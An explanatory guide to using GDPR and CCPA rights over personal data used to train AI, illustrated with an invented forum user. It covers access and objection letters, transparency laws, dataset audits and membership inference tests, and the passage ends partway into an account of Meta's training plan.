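# Using GDPR and CCPA deletion and portability rights over data used to train AI

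## The rights and the places where training data is kept

Companies train AI models on very large collections of text, images and other material, much of it made by ordinary people, such as forum posts, photographs, reviews and conversations with chatbots. Two privacy laws give those people some control over what companies hold about them. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, has applied since May 2018. The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, or CCPA, took its present form after the state's voters amended it in 2020 and created the California Privacy Protection Agency to enforce it. The agency now uses the public name CalPrivacy, but many of its documents still use the abbreviation CPPA. Under either law, a person can ask a company what it holds about them, demand that it delete some of it, refuse some uses and get a copy.

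The GDPR defines *personal data* as any information relating to an identified or identifiable human being. The information need not be secret or sensitive, or include a name. A number, location or online identifier that leads to one person is enough. *Processing* covers nearly anything one can do with data, including storing it. The *controller* decides why and how to process the data, and must respond to the person's requests. A *processor*, such as a hosting company, handles data only on a controller's behalf. The CCPA uses similar terms, but it calls the data "personal information" and places the duties on a "business", which is defined partly by size.

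Katrin is an invented person who answers questions on a programming forum as nordlicht77 and has never given her real name there. She also has a public page of holiday and family photographs under her real name. For two years she has used a chatbot, and has shared with it details of her migraines, a dispute with her landlord and a good deal of half-finished code. In one version of the example she lives in Freiburg, Germany, and in the other she lives in Fresno, California, with the same online activity.

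### One forum post in four places

In 2021 Katrin answered a question about a Python script that misread dates. Her post contains twelve lines of corrected code and a remark that she found the fix during a night shift at a hospital laboratory in her town. If an AI developer trains a model on the post, traces of it may exist in four places, often controlled by different companies, and a right that works at one place may fail at another.

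Deletion and portability rights are easy to exercise over the forum's own database. Katrin's post is stored there in a record tied to an account, beside her email address. The forum can find it with one query, and she can show that the account is hers by logging in. Even after a deletion request, however, the CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) allow a business to leave the data in its backups until it restores them to an active system, or next uses them for a sale, a disclosure or a commercial purpose.

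A training dataset, the stored collection from which a model learns, holds a separate copy. Its maker may have obtained the post by web scraping, the automated copying of public pages, or bought it from the forum or a middleman. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) traces personal data through this supply chain and reports that developers often clean the text before training, which can include removing names and other direct identifiers. The name nordlicht77 may therefore be gone while the remark about the night shift survives. If Katrin now deletes her forum account, nothing happens to this copy unless somebody tells its holder. Under the GDPR, the forum must inform each recipient to whom it disclosed the data and, for data it made public, take reasonable steps to inform other controllers that are processing it. A Californian business must notify the third parties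 to whom it sold or shared the data. Both duties are limited where notification is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The forum can write to a buyer listed in its accounts, but it may not know who scraped the post and so be unable to notify them.

The dataset's holder may also be unable to tell which lines belong to Katrin in Freiburg. Article 11 of the GDPR frees a controller from most requests if it can demonstrate that it cannot identify the person, unless she supplies the missing information. Katrin's legal name may not appear in the dataset, so it would help to also send the address of the post and proof that the account is hers.

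Model weights, the numbers that determine what a trained model produces, don't store training data as records that can be looked up. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explain in *AB 3204* (2024), an analysis of a bill on AI training, that a spreadsheet keeps data in columns, while training spreads each item across a network's connections. Grasshoff and colleagues point out that a model may fail to retain an item from its training data, and may also produce information that the data never contained. Searching the dataset for Katrin's post therefore doesn't show what the model has kept. Models do sometimes keep text closely enough to reproduce it, which researchers call memorisation. The European Data Protection Board, which is made up of the EU's national regulators, considers that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even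 when its developer never intended the model to produce any.

A stranger would notice the personal data in a model's outputs. For example, someone might ask a chatbot who nordlicht77 is and get an answer that mentions a hospital laboratory in Freiburg. The company that runs the chatbot may have licensed the model from another company, and may have trained it further on its own data. It can add an output filter, which blocks certain answers without changing the model's weights. Some operators also reuse users' messages and the model's answers as training data. Katrin's chatbot history may therefore pass through fewer companies than her forum post. One company may collect the history, build the dataset, train the model and serve the answers, so one request can in principle reach all four places.

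Most chains are longer. Grasshoff and colleagues use "models in the dark" to mean models that others derive from an earlier one without enough transparency to trace them. They note that companies in these chains typically know little about anyone more than one step away, and conclude that developers cannot yet meet many of the GDPR's requirements with existing techniques. Their review of legal and technical literature is good evidence of what published methods can do, but weaker evidence of how companies respond to actual requests.

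### Whom the two laws protect, and against whom

The GDPR protects people regardless of citizenship. It applies to any controller that processes data in the context of an establishment in the EU, wherever the processing takes place. It also applies to a controller with no EU establishment if that controller offers goods or services to people in the EU, or monitors their behaviour there, and the processing relates to that activity. Katrin in Freiburg can therefore use her rights against an American company that offers its chatbot in Germany. Against an American firm that only scrapes old forum posts and offers no goods or services in Europe, she would have to argue that the scraping amounts to monitoring. Katrin in Fresno, who has never lived in Europe, has GDPR rights against the forum if it operates from an office in Berlin.

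A controller can be any size. A two-person start-up, a university or a charity that scrapes the forum is a controller. The main exemption for individuals covers purely personal or household activity.

California protects its residents, including those who are temporarily away, and it binds a much narrower set of companies. According to the CPPA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the CCPA applies to a for-profit business that does business in California, decides why and how to process people's information, and meets at least one of these thresholds:

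- gross annual revenue of $26.625 million or more in the preceding calendar year;
- buying, selling or sharing the personal information of 100,000 or more California residents or households;
- earning half or more of its annual revenue from selling or sharing Californians' personal information.

The revenue threshold was $25 million until January 2025. Orrick's *California Privacy Protection Agency increases fines and penalties for 2025* (2024) explained that the agency must adjust it for inflation every two years. The next change is therefore due in January 2027. The law generally does not cover non-profit organisations or government agencies. The volume threshold counts only buying, selling and sharing, so a small developer that scrapes a million Californians' posts for its own model and passes them to nobody does not obviously meet it.

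The CCPA's definition of personal information also excludes "publicly available" information, and this second limit matters even more to someone whose data is already on the open web. The exclusion covers information that a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made available to the general public, as well as information that someone else published after the person disclosed it without restricting it to a specific audience. Katrin's open photo page and forum posts probably count as publicly available, but a photograph she showed only to named friends probably does not. The GDPR has no comparable exemption, so a post remains personal data even if anyone can read it.

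As first proposed, a 2024 California bill would have narrowed the gap for AI by providing that information gathered by automated mass extraction from websites does not count as publicly available. Industry groups objected that information stays public however someone reads it, and raised the constitutional right to receive information. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008* (2024) records that the bill's author agreed to drop the provision. The CCPA therefore gives Katrin in Fresno the most control over her chatbot history, which she typed in private, and the least over the public material that scrapers can take most easily.

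### The rights side by side

The main GDPR rights here are access (Article 15), erasure (Article 17), portability, which means getting a copy that another service can read (Article 20), and objection to a use of the data (Article 21). The CCPA has rough counterparts, and the outcome of many cases depends on the differences.

| | GDPR | CCPA |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Confirmation that the controller holds data, a copy of it, and details such as purposes, recipients, storage period and any available information on the source | Right to know: the categories or specific pieces of information, the kinds of source, the purposes, and the kinds of third party that receive it |
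| Deletion | Right to erasure, if one of six grounds applies and no exception does | Right to delete, with no ground needed, subject to eight exceptions; until the end of 2026 it covers only information that the business collected from the person |
| Objection or opt-out | Right to object to processing that rests on a public task or on legitimate interest; absolute right to stop direct marketing | Right to opt out of the sale of information and of its sharing for cross-context advertising; right to limit uses of sensitive information |
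| Portability | Machine-readable copy of data the person provided, where processing is automated and rests on consent or a contract | Portable copy as part of the right to know |
| Deadline | One month, plus two more for complex or numerous requests | 45 calendar days, plus 45 more with notice and a reason; at most 15 business days for opt-outs and limits |
| Cost | Free, except for manifestly unfounded or excessive requests and extra copies | Two requests to know a year are free; deletion is normally free |
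| Identity check | The controller may ask for more information if it has reasonable doubts | The business may refuse to disclose or delete if it cannot verify the person |

The two laws set slightly different deadlines. Under the CCPA, a business must acknowledge a request to know or delete within 10 business days and has 45 days from receipt to respond, however long the identity check takes. Under the GDPR, the controller has a month either to report what it has done or to explain why it has not acted and tell the person that she can complain to a regulator or go to court. With extensions, a reply can lawfully take about three months under either law.

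Identity checks are hardest to pass for people who posted under a pseudonym. Katrin can prove to the forum that she is nordlicht77 by logging in. A dataset company has no account to check her against, and it has good reason to be careful, because giving one person's data to an impostor is itself a privacy breach. Under the CPPA's regulations, a business that cannot verify someone who asks for specific pieces of information must then consider the request as one for the categories of information, though the same doubt about identity may defeat that request too. An opt-out request is usually easier to make, because the agency's list of common reasons for refusing one does not include failure to verify identity.

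The table's row on objection does not show the largest difference between the two laws. Article 21 of the GDPR lets a person object to a use itself, on grounds relating to her particular situation. The controller must then stop, unless it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override her interests or needs the data for legal claims. The CCPA's nearest equivalent is the right to opt out of the sale or sharing of data. A company that trains its own model on its own users' chats neither sells the chats nor shares them for advertising, so the opt-out does not apply. The CCPA does restrict a business to uses that are reasonably necessary and proportionate, and that fit what people expect or have agreed to, but this duty on the company does not give Katrin a right she can exercise.

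In Europe, a person's rights also depend on which legal basis the company chooses for using their data. Every use of personal data needs one of the six bases listed in Article 6. If the chatbot company relies on consent, Katrin can withdraw it at any time and can claim a portable copy of her data. If it relies on a contract with her, she can claim the copy but has no right to object. If it relies on legitimate interest, which needs no consent but requires the company to weigh its interest against hers, she can object but cannot claim a portable copy. One company may use one basis for storing chats and another for training on them. An access request is therefore a sensible first step, because it reveals the purposes for which the company uses the data, and the company must state the legal basis for each in its privacy notice.

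### When a company must delete and when it may refuse

A request for erasure in Europe has to fit at least one of the six grounds in Article 17(1):

- The controller no longer needs the data for the purposes for which it collected or otherwise processed them.
- The person withdraws the consent on which the processing rests, and no other legal basis supports it.
- The person objects under Article 21 and the controller has no overriding legitimate grounds, or the person objects to direct marketing.
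- The controller has processed the data unlawfully.
- EU or national law obliges the controller to erase them.
- The controller collected the data while offering an online service directly to a child.

The grounds of objection and unlawful processing are likely to matter most for training data. Katrin never consented to a scraper copying her post, so she has no consent to withdraw, and the scraper will say that it still needs the data. That leaves her to object, or to argue that the scraper had no valid legal basis from the start. While the controller weighs an objection, Article 18 lets her demand that it restrict its use of her data, which broadly means storing the data and doing nothing else with it. Nothing in the wording of the ground for children's data requires the person to still be a child when she makes the request.

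Under Article 17(3), the controller may keep data to the extent that processing is necessary for freedom of expression and information; for a legal obligation or a public task; for public health; for archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research or statistics, where erasure would probably make the work impossible or seriously impair it; or for legal claims. A university that compiles a language dataset is an obvious candidate for the research exception. A commercial developer would first have to show that training its product is research or statistics, and then that losing one person's posts would seriously impair it, which is hard to show for a single item among billions. National law can add further limits. Ireland, where several large American technology companies have their European headquarters, has such restrictions in its Data Protection Act 2018, as the Data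 Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* notes.

In California, by contrast, a resident need not give a reason for requesting deletion, and disputes are about the exceptions. Margau lists eight in *Handling Deletion Requests Under the CCPA*, a guide from a compliance software company. A business may keep information it reasonably needs to complete a transaction or provide a requested service, protect security, find and fix errors in its systems, or meet legal obligations. It may also keep information it reasonably needs to exercise free speech or protect another person's, comply with the state's law on electronic communications, carry out certain public-interest research for which the person gave informed consent, or support internal uses that fit the person's expectations and the context in which she gave the information. A separate provision preserves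 legal claims.

The exception for internal uses is the most open to interpretation. A chatbot company could argue that improving the model is an internal use its customers expect. Katrin could answer that someone who asks about her migraines does not expect the text to shape a product for millions of strangers. The exception's wording helps her because it ties the use to her expectations. If a company keeps data under an exception, the CPPA's regulations bar it from using that data for anything else, so the chatbot company cannot lawfully train on records it keeps for its tax accounts. A company must also explain a refusal in detail and delete whatever the exception does not cover.

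### Personal data and a person's contributions

People who ask for deletion may want to take back facts about themselves or work they created. Privacy law is built around facts about people. In Katrin's forum post, the remark about the night shift is a fact about her, while the twelve lines of Python for reading a date are her work.

As long as the forum stores the whole post under nordlicht77, next to her email address, it is reasonable to treat all of it as information relating to her. The pseudonym does not change that for a company that can link it to her. The GDPR defines pseudonymisation as processing after which nobody can attribute the data to a particular person without additional information, kept separately, and the forum has that information. California's list of identifiers also includes aliases and account names that someone could reasonably link to a particular person or household.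 Without the name and the remark, the working code that remains identifies no one and contains little or no personal data, though it may be the part of the post most useful to a developer of coding models.

Under the CPPA's regulations, a business may comply with a deletion request by erasing, deidentifying or aggregating the information. The forum could replace nordlicht77 with "deleted user", cut the remark and keep the code on the page, and it would have a good argument that it had done everything the law requires. A European controller could similarly argue that truly anonymous code is no longer personal data, so Article 17 does not apply to it.

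Copyright may also cover the code, but it is a separate right. It protects original expression, whether or not the work identifies anybody, and belongs to the author or whoever has acquired it. It comes with no free request procedure or one-month deadline. Katrin's twelve short, functional lines may not be original enough to qualify, and she may have given the forum a broad licence when she accepted its terms. The two rights can also belong to different people. If a friend took the beach photograph on Katrin's page, the image is her personal data, but the friend normally owns the copyright. In Freiburg, she can ask the operator of an image dataset to erase it, while the friend would have to bring any claim for unauthorised copying.

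## Finding out who holds the data and whether it was used for training

Katrin has accounts with the forum and the chatbot company, so she knows to ask them about her data. She does not know who scraped her posts or her holiday photographs. In principle the scrapers should tell her, because the GDPR requires companies to inform people when they get their data from other sources, but this duty has an exception that fits large-scale scraping fairly well. She may have to rely on what AI developers and data sellers publish about themselves.

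### Writing the request

The GDPR prescribes no form for an access request. Katrin can write to the contact address in the company's privacy notice, and a short letter will do:

> I request access to my personal data under Article 15 of the GDPR. Please send me a copy of everything you hold about me, including any copy in datasets you use to train, adapt or test AI models. Please tell me where you obtained the data, what you use it for, how long you will keep it, and who has received it, by name. Have you used my data to train a model? If so, please name the dataset and the model, and give your legal basis under Article 6. Please describe any data you hold that you cannot search. I am writing from the email address of my account.

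In Fresno, she would call this a "request to know" and send it through a channel the business lists for such requests. She should ask for the specific pieces of information as well as the categories. She should also ask for everything since January 2022, because the standard reply only has to cover the previous twelve months.

The two laws oblige a company to answer different parts of the letter.

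| Question | GDPR access request | CCPA request to know |
|---|---|---|
| What do you hold? | A copy of the data | The specific pieces, if she asks for them |
| Where did you get it? | Any available information on the source | Categories of source |
| What do you use it for? | The purposes | The purposes of collecting, selling or sharing it |
| Who has received it? | Recipients by name, unless the company cannot identify them | Categories of third party |
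| How long will you keep it? | The planned period, or the criteria for setting it | Belongs in the company's notice, not in the reply |
| What is your legal basis? | Belongs in the company's notice, not in the reply | No equivalent |
| Which datasets and models? | No express duty | No express duty |

The European entry on recipients comes from a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice against the Austrian postal service, which had told a customer only what kinds of company received his data. The last row is the weak point for anyone interested in AI, but Katrin still has two arguments. First, a copy of her chats in a training dataset is data the company holds, so her request covers it even if it is stored outside her account. Second, training is a purpose, and the company must disclose its purposes. If it trains on her chats, saying that it uses them "to improve our services" is a poor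 answer.

### What the replies leave out

Large consumer services have become reasonably good at the basic procedure for answering access requests. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025) compared the replies of major online services in 2018 and 2023 and found the process satisfactory for nearly all of them, but the amount of data they provided varied greatly. These are the easy cases, since the person has an account with the company.

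A company can give several plausible reasons for saying little about training. The GDPR lets it protect trade secrets when it answers, and it will probably claim that the composition of its datasets is one, although the regulation's preamble warns that this should not lead to a refusal to provide any information at all. It may also say that it cannot search the dataset. In California, the CCPA regulations excuse a business from searching records only if they are hard to search, it keeps them solely for legal or compliance purposes, and it neither sells them nor uses them commercially. It must also describe what it left unsearched. A dataset used for a commercial product therefore does not qualify. A company has a stronger defence in the CCPA's exclusion of publicly available information. However, *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) notes that biometric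 information a business collects without the person's knowledge does not count as publicly available. That could help with Katrin's photographs if a company has measured the faces in them.

Data brokers, which sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship, perform worse than the big consumer services. *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) examined the online request procedures of 250 of the 522 brokers then on California's register. It found that 43% did not let people exercise all their rights and that 72% violated the CCPA in at least one way. The audit covered the request forms, not the completeness of the replies. Few people ask brokers what they have collected. Among brokers that published figures, the median had received 10 such requests in a year, compared with 7,037 requests to delete.

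A reply about the model itself would be less exact than one about the dataset. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that if a model counts as personal data, Article 15 applies to it, and suggests that the developer could probe it with structured prompts or invite the person to propose some. Nobody can extract everything a model has retained about a person, and models invent facts, so the paper recommends that the developer present the results as approximations. Katrin can run a crude version of this test herself by asking a chatbot about nordlicht77. She should first switch off any web search, since the chatbot may otherwise find her post online. An answer that mentions the hospital laboratory would be some evidence that the model was trained on her post, but a blank answer would be very weak evidence that it wasn't.

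### Companies that got the data from somewhere else

Article 14 of the GDPR applies to companies that scrape personal data. A controller that gets personal data from a source other than the person it describes must tell that person the controller's identity, the kinds of data it has, where the data came from, and its purpose and legal basis for using them. It must do so within a month at most. If companies followed this rule strictly, Katrin would hear from every company that scraped her data within a month of the scraping.

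Article 14(5)(b) lifts the duty to inform people where doing so "proves impossible or would involve a disproportionate effort". The controller must then take steps to protect people's interests, including making the information public. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) applied this exemption to AI in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), open for comment from July until 30 October 2026. The draft covers private companies that scrape data for AI training or reuse a dataset scraped by others. It does not cover brokers that scrape only to supply others, or companies' use of their own customers' data.

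To rely on the exemption under the draft, the controller has to weigh the effort of informing people against the effect on those it leaves uninformed. PPC Land (2026), a news site on digital marketing, reports that the controller may do this for the dataset as a whole instead of item by item. The number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards all affect the result. The EDPB gives two examples. A developer that gathers twenty years of material from social media and forums, covering a great many people and with no direct identifiers, can probably rely on the exemption. A provider that adapts a model using two years of discussion in a closed group of 5,000 people, with their full names and email addresses attached, has to write to them.

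Katrin's post about dates fits the first case closely. Her photo page, which is under her real name, fits neither case. If a scraper removed the names, the page would come closer to the exemption. An awkward side effect of the rules is that the more carefully a developer cleans its data, the weaker its duty to tell Katrin about the data and the harder it becomes to find her records when she asks.

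A developer that uses the exemption must always publish a notice. Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026), a law firm's commentary, says the notice may have to list the sources "to the greatest extent possible", say whether they are publicly accessible, and describe the crawler, the program that collected the pages. The draft guidelines also suggest, as good practice, a searchable list of the domains and page addresses, the dates of collection and, for a bought dataset, the original controller's contact details. This would be the most useful part of the document for someone like Katrin, who could search for the address of her thread to see whether it had been collected. However, the list is only a suggestion in a draft, and National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) points out that the draft also concedes that a controller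 may not always know what it has collected. Such a controller could not publish an exact list.

### When the company cannot tell who is asking

Suppose Katrin finds a developer that scraped the forum, and it replies that it cannot tell which data are hers. If it can demonstrate this, Article 11 may excuse it from fulfilling her rights of access, correction, erasure, restriction and portability. The developer must tell her where possible that it cannot identify her, but it need not collect or keep extra information just to answer her.

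Scrapers will often be unable to tell which records concern the person making a request. SKW Schwarz, a German law firm, observes that people in indirectly collected data are often not individually identifiable. But the company has to prove that it cannot identify the person. Article 11 of the GDPR applies when a company cannot tell whether a record concerns the requester. It does not cover the difficulty of finding a record in an enormous dataset, so a developer that merely finds the search expensive needs another argument.

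Katrin can supply the missing information by sending the post's date, the username and an exact sentence from the post along with its address. A text search can find the sentence even if the username has been removed. To prove the account is hers, she could offer to add a phrase of the company's choosing to her public forum profile. Under the GDPR's preamble, controllers should not refuse additional information of this kind. The drawback is that a company that had only her text would now have her name too, so she might reasonably write under the pseudonym first and give her name only if the company insists.

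Similarly, the CCPA does not require a business to re-identify or link information that it does not ordinarily keep in a form that counts as personal information.

### What developers and brokers must publish

Two recent laws require AI developers to publicly describe their training data. Both can help Katrin choose where to send a request, though neither was written mainly for people in her position.

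Under Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train it. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, note that one purpose of the summary is to help people exercise their rights, including data protection rights. The duty began on 2 August 2025. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, providers have until August 2027 for models already on the market by then. In the European Commission's template, providers name the large public datasets they used and the domains that supplied the most scraped content, in general the top tenth. The list could well include a busy programming forum, but it will not include a site as small as a family photo page.

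The same researchers keep a public scoreboard, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. They have found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them from A+ to F, with separate grades for transparency and usefulness. Small, open projects such as the French company Pleias and Switzerland's Apertus got the highest grades. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got a D+ for usefulness, and Google's two got a C. On a preliminary count, another 46 models should have a summary but appear not to. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

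California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" on twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, when the data was collected, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether it includes personal information. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), another law firm's analysis, examined the first two important disclosures, from OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that neither named a specific dataset. Both companies said that their data may include personal information, and both listed user data, subject to opt-outs, among their sources. From the mention of user data, Katrin can learn only that her chatbot conversations could be in the training data.

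*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the law does not require a searchable list of individual works. The AI company xAI has sued over even the current level of detail, arguing among other things that the law compels speech and gives away trade secrets. A federal judge refused in March to suspend the law for xAI. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November. Developers must still publish the required information in the meantime.

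Since 2026, data brokers registered in California must state whether they have sold people's data to a developer of generative AI, or shared it with one, in the past year. Stanford HAI's *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI* (2026) counts 32 that sell to such developers. That is few enough to write to them all, and the *California Data Broker Registry* (2026) lets anyone filter brokers by type of buyer and find their contact details. However, brokers do not have to name the buyers in the registry or say what the buyers did with the data. According to Stanford HAI, little is known about how AI developers use the data they buy. A start-up might, for example, buy location data for a shopping tool and never train on it.

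The register's entries can also be wrong, and some brokers may be missing from it, so a "no" there is weaker evidence than a "yes". CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) reports that brokers have filed incorrect information, and warns of a $200 fine for each day an error stands, even if the mistake was honest. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?* found hundreds of brokers that had registered in one American state but not in others.

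### Looking inside an open dataset

Katrin can search some training datasets herself because they are open to anyone. Many draw on Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has copied large parts of the web for years and offers an index searchable by page address. If her thread is in the index, she knows at least that a copy was available for others to use. For images, Hong and colleagues describe a tool from the company Spawning that lets people search datasets on the hosting site Hugging Face for their own material and ask for its removal. An older tool searched LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images with captions, but the tool's website has closed. Strangers can also use such tools to look for Katrin.

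Hong and colleagues also audited one such dataset, DataComp CommonPool, which contains 12.8 billion image-caption pairs from web pages that Common Crawl copied between 2014 and 2022. Users have downloaded it more than two million times. In April 2025 the researchers downloaded a random sample of 12.8 million pairs, or one in a thousand. They used software to flag possible personal information in the captions and in any text visible in the images, then checked the flagged items by hand. From the confirmed cases they estimated totals for the full dataset, with margins of error.

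The audit found credit cards, passports, driving licences and birth certificates, some of them belonging to children. It estimates that the full dataset has at least 136,000 images of CVs belonging to people with a public presence online. The dataset's makers had used a tool to blur faces, but the audit estimates that it missed at least 100 million. The team manually confirmed 142 items in the sample that paired a full name with the person's religion, race or ethnicity, or sexual orientation, and 139 of those showed a face.

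The paper treats these figures as lower bounds, because the text search was limited to English and automated tools miss a lot. The tools also flagged names in 1.3 million captions, many of them mistakenly. A company that uses similar software to answer an access request will make both kinds of error.

CommonPool consists of links and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. In the sample, 21.4% of the links no longer worked. If Katrin takes down a beach photograph, later users of the dataset cannot download it from her page, but this does not remove the copies that earlier users made. Knowing that a photograph is in CommonPool does not tell her which models were trained on it. The dataset's makers intended it for research, but its licence allows commercial use, and companies often do not disclose what they train on.

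### Testing the model for a single record

A *membership inference* test tries to determine from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular document. Models tend to give a higher probability to text they were trained on, so the tester feeds in the document and checks whether the probabilities the model gives to each successive word or fragment are suspiciously high. Because predictable prose gets high probabilities anyway, the better tests compare the result with that of a reference model that was not trained on the document.

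Membership inference tests are commonly measured by AUC, the chance that the test scores a random training document above a random outside one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect test gets 1. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) scaled up one of the strongest known methods to models with up to a billion parameters. The method worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

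Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, tried the test under about the best conditions possible. They repeated a late stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. From each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, they inserted one at random and held back the other. The institute had already released the same run without the insertions, which served as a nearly perfect reference model. For documents that the model saw once, the main test reached an AUC of 0.767. With the threshold set to wrongly flag only 1% of outside documents, it identified 3.8% of those the model had trained on. A refined score with a separate threshold for each type of text raised this to 31.4%, but only with a reference model that no outsider would have. Tests with no reference model had AUCs within 0.07 of 0.5, the level of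 chance.

Suppose Katrin and others test a thousand posts, of which a hundred were in the training data. At the 3.8% detection rate, the test flags about four of those hundred and misses the other 96. It also flags nine of the other 900 posts, so most of the flagged posts were not in the training data.

In the same experiment, the test caught most documents once the model had seen them somewhere between four and eight times, so a forum answer that dozens of other sites have copied would be easier to detect. Detection also improved when the researchers pooled documents and tested whether the model had trained on the collection. Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detection, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. A forum could therefore more plausibly show that a developer had used its archive than Katrin could for her twelve lines of Python. These rates may not carry over to commercial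 models, which are far larger than OLMo 2 1B.

Katrin could not run the better versions of the test on her chatbot, because they need the model's word-by-word probabilities and a closely matched reference model, and a chat window provides neither. But if the developer has kept its dataset, it can search the data for her sentence about the night shift.

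## Refusing AI training before it happens

Refusing is most effective before training starts, when a developer can keep a person's forum post out of a model by deleting a few lines from a dataset. After training, the post has already influenced the model's weights, and nobody has a cheap, reliable way to undo that for one person. *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, a legal commentary from ztfr.eu, calls the right to object "largely theoretical" after training. A late objection is still worth sending, because the large developers release new models several times a year and may use the same data again.

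### When a company may train without asking

Private developers that scrape the web often rely on legitimate interest, which spares them from asking for consent. The EDPB adopted the final version of its general guidance on that legal basis on 10 November 2026. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), a company must meet three conditions:

- It pursues a lawful interest, which it has stated clearly and which exists now.
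- It needs the personal data for that interest, because no less intrusive method would reasonably work as well.
- The interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh the company's interest.

The company has to work through these conditions and write down its reasoning before it begins.

Most developers will meet the condition of having an interest. *Intérêt légitime et RGPD* (Wery, 2026) explains that the interest is the advantage a company hopes to gain, while the purpose is what it does with the data to gain it. A developer's interest might be selling a better coding assistant, and its purpose would be training the assistant on forum posts.

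It is harder for a developer to show that it needs the data. In its draft guidance on scraping, the EDPB suggests that developers consider synthetic data, set precise criteria for what they collect and filter out some categories of data. A coding model can learn from Katrin's twelve lines of Python without her username or the remark about her night shift, so the developer should have little reason to keep either. The developer of an image model cannot so easily remove Katrin from her family photographs, so it would have to explain why it needs pictures of identifiable people at all.

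The balance between the two sides depends on the kind of data, the effect on the person and what she could reasonably expect. Katrin posted in 2021 to help someone with a script and may not have expected a company to build a product from her answer. Inside Privacy's *Five key takeaways from recent EU developments on the GDPR's legitimate interests*, a law firm's note on the 2024 draft of the guidelines, reports the EDPB's view that a common practice is not automatically one that people reasonably expect. A developer's argument that everybody scrapes public forums therefore does not necessarily show that Katrin should have expected it.

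The final guidelines are somewhat more favorable to companies than the draft. According to Wery, the EDPB now recognizes commercial interests more fully and lets a company count the benefits of its processing and the safeguards that the GDPR already requires. Regulators should also not unduly replace a reasonable company's assessment with their own, though Wery thinks it remains unclear how far that restraint goes.

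Offering an opt-out helps a company in the balancing test for legitimate interest. In December 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, the EDPB issued an opinion on AI models that accepted legitimate interest as a possible basis for training. Mondaq's *EDPB opinion on AI models and data protection compliance* lists measures that can count in the company's favour, including a reasonable delay between collecting data and using it, and an unconditional right to opt out. This probably explains why several large companies let people refuse without giving a reason, which is more than Article 21 requires.

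### Sending an objection

Before objecting, Katrin should check in the company's privacy notice that its training rests on legitimate interest. She then has to give "grounds relating to" her particular situation. A general dislike of AI may not be enough, so she should say what the data reveal and why that matters to her:

> I object under Article 21(1) of the GDPR to your use of my personal data to develop, train, adapt or test AI models. I wrote the post at the address below under a pseudonym, but it mentions my workplace and working hours, so colleagues could identify me. Please restrict your use of the data under Article 18 while you consider this objection. If you have no overriding grounds, please erase the data under Article 17(1)(c), and tell me within one month which datasets you have removed it from.

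A company that wants to keep using a person's data after they object must have "compelling legitimate grounds", unless it needs the data for legal claims. According to Hogan Lovells' *New rigorous but practical EDPB guidelines on legitimate interest open for consultation*, another commentary on the 2024 draft, the EDPB sets this threshold higher than the ordinary balancing test. The company has to prove that its grounds are essential. It can therefore have a lawful basis for training in general and still lose against one person's objection.

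A bank that keeps a record of suspected fraud has an obvious compelling ground, but a developer of a commercial model does not, because it would have to show that it needs Katrin's post in particular, among billions. The developer has stronger practical arguments. It may say that it cannot tell which post is hers, but Katrin can answer this in the same way as for an access request. It may say that a model already exists, but that does not justify using the post in the next one. A developer facing a lawsuit over its dataset may also say that it must preserve the evidence, which could justify storing the post but not training on it again.

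An objection binds only the company that receives it. If the forum licenses its archive to developers, Katrin should object to the forum as well, preferably before the next delivery. She cannot object to a scraper she has never heard of, but a website can refuse scraping in general. The EDPB's draft lists skipping sites that "clearly oppose" scraping as one way to collect less data. A site usually states its opposition in a file called robots.txt, which asks named crawlers to stay away. Katrin can edit that file only if she controls the site that hosts her photographs, and crawlers can ignore it. A password works better. In Fresno, using one to restrict the photographs to chosen friends also means they probably no longer count as publicly available under the CCPA.

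### Meta's plan and the Cologne ruling

The main test of whether a company could train AI on millions of people's posts without consent was a plan by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. LexisNexis, a legal publisher, records that Meta told the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) in March 2024 that it planned to train its language model on public posts by adults across the EU and wider European Economic Area. The DPC is Meta's lead regulator because the company's European headquarters are in Ireland. The DPC raised several concerns, and noyb, the privacy organisation founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, filed complaints. In June 2024 Meta said it would pause the plan.

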